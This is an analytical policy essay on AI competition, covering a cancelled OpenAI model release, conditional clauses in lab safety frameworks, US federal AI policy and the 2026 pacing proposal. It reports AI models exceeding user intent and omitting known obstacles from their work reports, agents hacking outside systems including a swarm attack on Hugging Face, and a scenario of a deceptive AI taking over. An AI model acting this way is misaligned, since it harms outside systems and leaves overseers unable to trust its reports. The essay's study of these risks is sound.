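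Scrapping Astra 6.1 also seems to have done little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI may have lost sales in October, but it was still among the leaders in November. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, but there is no public count of how many did. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI said it scored 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, though *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the comparison left out nine of the tasks for Fable. Artificial Analysis, which has no stake in the result, also placed GPT-6.2 Astra above Google's newest model that month.

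It is less clear whether the wait produced a more honest model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This omission resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside OpenAI can check unless the company publishes the cancelled model's scores.

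OpenAI's standard also seems to have changed during the year. It released GPT-5.6 even though the system card reported that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. By September, OpenAI's models were more capable and its agents had caused a series of public incidents, so a similar fault was more dangerous and more embarrassing. This looks like learning from experience, as a careful company should, but it also means that the decision depended on OpenAI's judgement at the time rather than a fixed rule.

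Customers also want honesty and obedience. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then hides it is a bad product, so a company loses less by rejecting it than by rejecting a model that is pleasant to use but could help someone build a weapon. In the terms of the race models, this kind of safety carries a low safety tax. The tax isn't zero, however, because a model that stops to ask permission at every difficulty gets less done. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Jain said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and avoiding "laziness".

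Cancelling a release also leaves some of the risk. OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying AI model to build later versions, and in Gan's model, training a stronger system adds risk before any customer sees it. Jain said OpenAI wanted its internal development to be safe too, but outsiders can observe a cancelled launch far more easily than internal use.

The case shows that a company in a close race won't always release whatever it has. OpenAI found a fault, stopped, and lost little by stopping. The case gives less reason to expect the same restraint when a delay would last a year or when customers wouldn't notice the danger. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to a private company making it, because Anthropic might take advantage of a delay and the companies further behind have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns.

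### China, American competitors or better tools

The shorter tests have at least three possible explanations: competition with China, competition among American companies, and better testing tools.

The clearest evidence that Chinese competition can directly affect an American company's release schedule comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he wrote that having a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He didn't say that OpenAI would test them less, and a company can sometimes release a product sooner by dropping features or reordering its plans.

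In most of the other evidence, the competitors are American companies. In the Wall Street Journal's account of GPT-4o, the competitor is Google. The Financial Times linked the shorter tests of 2025 to OpenAI's competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. That spring, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry, without naming a country. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI compared it with Anthropic's best models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. The competitors in Jackson's account of the GPT-6.1 cancellation are also all American.

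Executives sometimes deny that a competitor set the release date. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI over concern that it was falling behind Google and Anthropic, and GPT-5.2 came out soon afterwards. An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. The company had been building the model for many months, and selected customers had been trying it for several weeks, which would mean it was finished before the code red. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in a panic, but it doesn't show how long anyone tested the model for dangerous capabilities, because those customers were judging its performance.

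Better tools explain part of the change. The Astra tests show that automation can do in days what would take people months, and OpenAI now uses AI attackers to search for weaknesses in its models. But a company with faster tools can choose either to release sooner or to run more tests in the same time. Better tools also don't easily explain why testers said in 2025 that they had too little time. Even with the tools of 2026, GPT-6 Astra needed nearly four more weeks because OpenAI had to build safeguards as well as run tests.

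On this evidence, competition among American companies best explains why they want to test quickly, and better tools partly explain how they can. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous employees and journalists' accounts of motives, and nearly all of it concerns OpenAI, so it is too limited to estimate each cause's share. When executives set release dates, they may also think about China more than they say.

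The release of GPT-4o fits the theoretical models in which American companies race even without a Chinese rival. OpenAI had about a week to test GPT-4o because it wanted to launch before a conference in California, and another year's lead over every Chinese developer would not have changed the conference date.

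## Safety policies that loosen when a competitor moves

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. Writing these rules in advance should help a company resist pressure to meet a launch date. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all made some of their promises depend on what other developers do. This means a company can lower its standards because a competitor's are lower, even when it has plenty of time.

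### What each company promised

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause when it came out.

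Google DeepMind had given itself more discretion two months earlier, when it wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. When it announced that version, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that one company's security measures benefit society much less if the rest of the field doesn't take them too.

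In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

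It still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. A highly capable model is one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
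- **Every close competitor is careful.** If all the competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation that advocates of racing worry about most. The first also makes Anthropic's caution depend on the size of its lead, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

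Other parts of the policy limit how far Anthropic can loosen its safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, called ASL-3, whatever competitors do. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks other developers already create, it must compare itself with them in a published risk report. If that argument is a major part of its case, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint most of the board.

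| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the company may do less | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | A competitor is close and not clearly careful |
| Public notice | Yes | Not mentioned | A comparison with competitors in a risk report |
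| Test of overall risk | No meaningful increase | Not mentioned | An explanation of why the benefits justify the risks |
| Minimum | Stronger than the competitor's safeguards | Not mentioned | ASL-3 protections |

Anthropic revised its policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Anthropic (2026) clarified on its policy page that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is much weaker than a commitment to pause. It later gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers. Google DeepMind published new versions of its framework in September 2025 and April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, calls it an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on complying with new laws and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

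No company is known to have used a competitor clause to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't made one. In August 2026, it also slowed GPT-6 Astra to add safeguards that its framework required. It would be harder for outsiders to tell whether Google DeepMind had used its clause. In February, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up its commitment because it expected careless competitors, before any had forced the choice.

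### Why a careful developer might not stop alone

Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. An executive told TIME more bluntly that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

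Some invented numbers show how this could be right. Suppose three developers are equally likely to reach very powerful AI first. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one does, 20% if the middle one does and 40% if the careless one does, so total risk is the average, about 23%. If the careful developer stops and the others carry on unchanged, total risk rises to 30%. If it stays in the race with weaker safeguards and its own risk doubles to 20%, total risk rises to about 27%, which is still lower than if it had stopped.

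A pause might also lead the other companies to slow down, although in Gan's model one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a rule that applied to all of them would.

The argument works better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help building a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so once a careless developer has released a capable model, strict filters on equally capable models prevent less harm. Theft is similar, because a thief who can easily steal one company's model gains little from breaking into a better-protected company to steal another like it. But a competitor's carelessness doesn't reduce the danger that a developer will lose control of its own model, because each poorly controlled system adds its own risk.

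Conditional promises can also raise standards. If the companies are in a trust dilemma, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives those competitors some assurance that their restraint won't simply hand Anthropic the lead. But the promise only binds Anthropic if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful, so one careless or secretive company is enough to cancel the obligation.

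### If every developer reasons this way

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was a binding promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post blames Anthropic's staff for that impression, recalling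 that they called the policy an explicit commitment in almost every conversation. Both accounts can be true, in which case the old policy was never as firm as many of its supporters believed.

The case for racing rests on the assumption that the leader's risk doesn't depend on its competitors. If the leader's safeguards depend on what competitors do, it can claim only that it would prefer to be safer, and its actual practice could drift toward that of the least careful developer.

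To see how far safeguards could loosen, suppose the careful and middle developers of the same three both have a clause that lets them loosen theirs as long as they stay slightly safer than the careless one. Each developer still has a one-in-three chance of arriving first, and the percentages are again the risk of catastrophe if that developer does.

| Step | Careful | Middle | Careless | Total risk |
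| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10% | 20% | 40% | 23% |
| The careless developer releases a dangerous model, and the middle one loosens its safeguards | 10% | 39% | 40% | 30% |
| The careful developer loosens its safeguards too | 38% | 39% | 40% | 39% |
| The careless developer, having lost its advantage in speed, cuts more | 38% | 39% | 60% | 46% |
| The other two follow | 58% | 59% | 60% | 59% |

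The careful developer is the safest of the three at every step and can truthfully say so, but its advantage over the careless developer falls from 30 points to 2. Total risk ends at 59%, about twice what it would have been if the careful developer had stopped at the start and the others had continued unchanged.

Public notice would give employees, customers and governments a valuable chance to object, but it wouldn't prevent any of these steps by itself. The next developer would also learn from it that the standard had been lowered.

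Requiring proof that overall risk won't rise would stop the middle developer, since its change raises total risk from 23% to 30%. Dropping out would raise it only to 25%. But the result of such a test depends on which alternative the developer compares its change with. When the careful developer's turn comes, it can argue that loosening leaves total risk at 39%, compared with 39.5% if it dropped out. It could also keep its safeguards and go more slowly. If that cut its chance of arriving first from one in three to one in ten, total risk would be about 37%.

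OpenAI's condition refers only to a "meaningful" increase in overall risk, so a series of small cuts to safeguards could each pass the test and still add up to a large increase. Comparing every change with the original safeguards would close this gap. An outside reviewer would also help, because a company has an interest in concluding that it may relax its own rules.

A fixed minimum is the only one of these conditions that stops the fall without requiring anyone to forecast what competitors will do. If the careful and middle developers had promised never to let their own risk exceed 25%, total risk would have peaked at 37% instead of 59%, even with the careless developer's risk at 60%. But the minimum has to be specific. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that when OpenAI added its clause in 2025, it had not worked out how to respond to the most dangerous level of capability.

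Anthropic's ASL-3 promise sets a minimum for safeguards, not for risk, and the same safeguards leave more risk as models become more capable. In the February policy, Anthropic planned protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapons. It recommended that the industry use stricter safeguards that hold even against attackers with plenty of money and staff. If a competitor is careless, Anthropic could therefore keep its promise and still fall well below the standard it recommends.

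### The November 2026 statement

Anthropic's critics made the February change part of a public campaign when the company listed its shares. On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build the thing it warns about, recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building its more capable successors. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cited the decision to drop the unilateral commitments to pause.

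The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and several well-known AI safety researchers. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

The accusation that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate, at least for the commitment to pause. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, because Anthropic announced it, explained it and recorded it in a public changelog. The signatories single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company, and they don't try to show that its models are more dangerous than OpenAI's or Google's. The range of signatories is weak evidence about the clause itself, since Verdon presumably doesn't want Anthropic to pause.

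Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly. A spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company had sought to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Either that or its opposite, the falling sequence above, could happen under clauses that respond to competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

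Amodei went further than the spokesperson on the day the shares began trading. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that he promised Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. Anthropic has also taken some steps on its own since February. But if a careless competitor drew close, the February policy would let the company continue, while Amodei's pledge would require it to wait.

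Anthropic's board and trust would then have to decide which to follow. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and win a majority of shareholder votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees. They would have a financial reason to, because each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing and a long delay could reduce its value.

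## China as a reason against AI oversight in Washington

A law can bind every developer at once, unlike a company's own safety policy. Critics of racing argue that fear of China is a main reason the United States still has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. American officials have cited China as a reason against oversight since early 2025. The argument has worked best against proposals to slow AI down and less well against modest safety rules. Many opponents of those rules would oppose them even if China had no AI industry.

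### From Paris to the executive order

In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report basic safety information to the government. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

Vance aimed most of his argument about regulation at Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes his warning that too many rules could cripple the industry. He raised China separately, when he cautioned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian governments. The speech changed no American law, but the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration on AI, which China signed.

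Vance has also used China as a reason not to pause. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote his worry that if America stopped to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on military AI: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Hegseth was talking about the armed forces rather than companies, but few officials have stated the trade-off between speed and alignment so openly.

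The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (White House, 2025), followed in July 2025. In the foreword, Trump wrote that America needed "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" because its competitors were racing to exploit AI. The plan made no new law. It directed agencies to cut red tape, to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk. But it called for research into how AI models work and for government tests of the national security risks from frontier models, so the administration did not treat all safety work as an obstacle to winning.

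Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements for it warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. An attempt to put a similar ban into that year's defence bill also failed.

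Trump then acted without Congress. In his executive order of December 11, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he declared that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. He did not name China, and none of his specific complaints depended on Chinese AI. He objected that fifty sets of rules burden start-ups, that some state laws force ideological bias into AI models, and that some reach beyond the state's own borders.

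The order gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it considered onerous and, as far as federal law allows, deny those states some of their broadband funding.
- Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that don't pass such laws or agree not to enforce them.
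- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones.
- White House advisers had to draft a law overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stayed in force unless a court or Congress removed them. The White House (2026) proposed a national framework, which was still a proposal that summer. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill that would override state AI laws for three years. The bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that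 the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The White House Accord and a blocked bill

By September 2026, after AI agents from several companies had broken into outside computer systems, more politicians wanted rules. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Trump remained opposed. Asked that week whether he would support slowing AI development over cybersecurity and safety fears, he cited China and said "Whoever wins AI wins" (The News International, *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?*, 2026).

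On September 29 Trump instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new term for AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that companies building frontier models should have:

1. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure the model does not hack into systems in unintended ways.
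2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

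For a company with no outside auditor, keeping these promises would be a real change. But an auditor can only report problems to people who may not want to hear them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee might have made those warnings harder to ignore, but it would still have answered to the company's owners. Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

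Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, confirms that the attempt failed. Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Because there was no recorded vote, the episode doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill or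 that China was the reason it failed.

Cruz had been holding his own safety talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz said he wanted to move forward and was frustrated by the lack of agreement.

The election made a law more likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But no such standard existed in early December, so the accord still depended on the companies keeping their promises. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that Congress would also have to override Trump's veto. That takes two thirds of each chamber,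 so supporters need many Republicans as well as every Democrat.

### What safety rules would cost the lead

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the writer Scott Alexander accepts that America should try to beat China and argues that safety rules would hardly affect its chances. He starts from America's compute advantage of about ten to one, which he thinks puts it one to two years ahead.

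Alexander then estimates the cost of the rules under discussion, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about dangerous results. The testing groups METR and Apollo Research do similar tests on budgets he puts at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million on testing and $25 billion or more on training a next-generation model, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost.

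People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and location tracking for chips, which he expects safety advocates to ask for next. With the full 2%, American companies could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times.

Alexander doesn't convert this loss into time, but his figures make the conversion possible. The table is based on the assumptions that a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months and that each further doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time.

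| Added cost of training | American compute advantage | Lead lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 times | None |
| 1%, for the current rules | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| 2%, with audits and chip tracking | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 20%, if the estimate is ten times too low | 8.3 times | 1 to 2 months |
| 100%, for ten rules that each cost 10% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

The 1% is a rough guess based on conversations, but the true figure would have to be ten times higher before the rules caused a delay of even a month or two. Alexander concedes that many expensive rules together could decide a close race, and that strict regulation would be more dangerous once China solves its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s. He thinks decisions about selling chips to China matter far more than any safety rules.

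Rules that make companies wait could reduce the American lead much more than rules that make them spend money. OpenAI took 27 days to add safeguards to GPT-6 Astra. If a law imposed a delay of that length and all development stopped in the meantime, the United States would lose between a tenth and a quarter of its lead, which the AI Futures Project estimated at four to eight months. In practice, a company can keep working on its next model while it waits to release the current one, and Chinese developers who learn from American releases would also have to wait. The loss would therefore be smaller than 27 days, though probably larger than any in the first three rows of the table.

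Some safety rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and security that stops a model from getting out also helps protect it from Chinese spies. Alexander adds that modest rules now could prevent an accident that would lead a panicked government to impose much harsher ones.

Opponents of regulation argue the burden would be far heavier. Cruz has said America should beat China by out-innovating it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". A technology lobbyist warned that a fractured system of state laws "will only slow us down". As Arbel and Tokson quote them, neither statement includes an estimate of the delay.

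Their case is strongest against rules on the use of AI. Colorado's 2024 law, which Trump's executive order singles out, requires organisations that use AI in important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander agrees that such duties could discourage schools, hospitals and small businesses from using AI at all. He also thinks this would help China, which he expects to compete mainly by putting slightly weaker AI to work faster. But that objection has little force against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which put their main duties on a few very large companies. And the complaint about fifty sets of state rules is a reason to replace them with one good federal law.

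### A race without a finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the premise that Alexander accepts. They argue that competition in AI, unlike the race to the moon, has no finish line. A country that gets ahead in military AI gains a temporary advantage, because others soon copy or steal what it has learned. It could make the advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. Arbel and Tokson think anyone who means this by "winning" should say so.

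Their best recent example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Researchers had long suspected that letting a model reason for longer before answering would make it more capable. OpenAI revealed little about its method, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model. Developers also copy by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

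Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a few countries or companies have stayed ahead. They explain that these technologies require factories and practical manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than an idea. Part of the American lead in AI is also hard to copy, because it depends on chips and data centres.

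The hardest case for them is recursive self-improvement. If AI could quickly build better AI, a lead of a few months might become permanent. They doubt that progress would stay fast enough for this, since chips and electricity would become bottlenecks and a rival would soon begin the same process. Their argument is plausible but far from certain. In the fast takeoff that Gan modelled, companies cover the second half of the capability scale in about three months, so a rival four months behind could reach the same capability after the most important decisions had been made.

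If Arbel and Tokson are right, both the military and the safety case for racing are weaker. Arriving first would only delay the risk of an accident in a Chinese project, and that delay would be all the United States got in return for whatever safety it gave up while racing.

They want the government to weigh the benefits of an American lead against the harm from accidents, as it does with medicines, cars and toxic chemicals, instead of treating the race as a reason to skip the comparison. A government could accept their view and still reject a particular safety rule as too expensive.

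### Whether oversight would be stronger without the China argument

Much of the opposition to AI rules doesn't depend on China. In their 2024 election platform, Republicans promised to repeal the earlier executive order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Congress has also never passed a general privacy law for the internet, even in the many years before anyone talked about an AI race. Cruz also blocked a bill that has little to do with who builds superintelligence first. It came from a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, and would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. He blocked it on September 30, 2026, the day after he stopped Warner's bill, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

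Industry money is another likely cause. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, calls the China argument "a self-serving con". He points out that its loudest advocates profit from AI's growth and that the administration using it has allowed Nvidia to sell AI chips to China. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, is not neutral either, because he sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules.

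Even an insincere argument can influence policy. Hyams says that some investors used to attack safety rules by claiming that any delay in AI leads to deaths, and that they switched to China because the older argument was unpopular. If so, the new argument presumably persuades people whom the older one did not. Also, some people who cite China do not oppose regulation in general. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere. Amodei wants a slowdown, but only as much as the American lead allows, a limit that is hard to explain by lobbying alone.

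State laws are the best evidence that the China argument doesn't always succeed. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. Companies that break these laws face fines of up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Those sums are small for the companies, but the accord has no fines. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium is also evidence, since supporters had made China a central part of their campaign for it.

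But the two state laws mostly require disclosure, and neither makes a company get permission before releasing a model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people would use them. That objection was not about China, so strong rules can fail for other reasons.

Without the China argument, Washington would probably still have left AI companies largely to regulate themselves in 2025. It might have passed a federal disclosure law after the incidents of 2026, since members of both parties wanted to act and such a law would shorten the US lead by a few days, by Alexander's figures. The argument is stronger against a regulator that could hold back a dangerous model for months, as the FDA can with a drug. That kind of oversight would do the most to stop a company from cutting corners, but it would also shorten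 the lead the most, and Trump has already cited China as his reason for refusing to slow down.

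## Using a lead to buy time for safety: the 2026 pacing proposal

Unlike Trump, some people who want America to stay ahead of China think its lead makes slowing down possible. They argue that a country six months ahead can stop for almost six months and still be ahead. In their view, the leader should move fast while models are too weak to do much harm, then use its spare months to work on safety when the danger is greatest.

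The pacing proposal is the strongest reply to the claim that racing erodes the leader's safety advantage. Its supporters can admit that racing makes the leader somewhat less careful along the way, as long as the leader makes up for it when care matters most. That works only if the lead is long enough and the leader actually stops.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, that a lead could buy time for safety. He expected AI to take over AI research and squeeze years of progress into months. He thought the United States would rush through that period with no margin for safety if its lead were two months, but could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to do extra alignment work.

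That October, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. He wanted to use the advantage for military superiority and to win over other countries by sharing AI's benefits, but he did not propose using it to slow down.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has two endings. In both, OpenBrain, a fictional American company two months ahead of a Chinese rival, finds signs that the AI doing most of its research is deceiving it. In one ending, a committee of executives and officials votes to carry on because of the rival, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes to use OpenBrain's lead to slow down. The company goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and outside researchers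 help to align its successors.

The better ending needs a lot to go right. Alignment work succeeds very quickly, and the government gives OpenBrain most of the other American companies' computing power, so no domestic competitor can take advantage of the delay.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Pacing means developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up. In late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They wanted governments to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, such as ways to check that a company is doing what it promised, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

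A day after the open letter's publication, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Leicht and Singer (2026) put the number at nearly 1,400 by mid-September (*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*).

Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he says two things convinced him that AI companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

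He still thinks the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment.

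If he is right, a month of delay is more useful late in the race than early, which is the best reason to build a lead and then use it to slow down, rather than going slowly throughout.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify them. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did.

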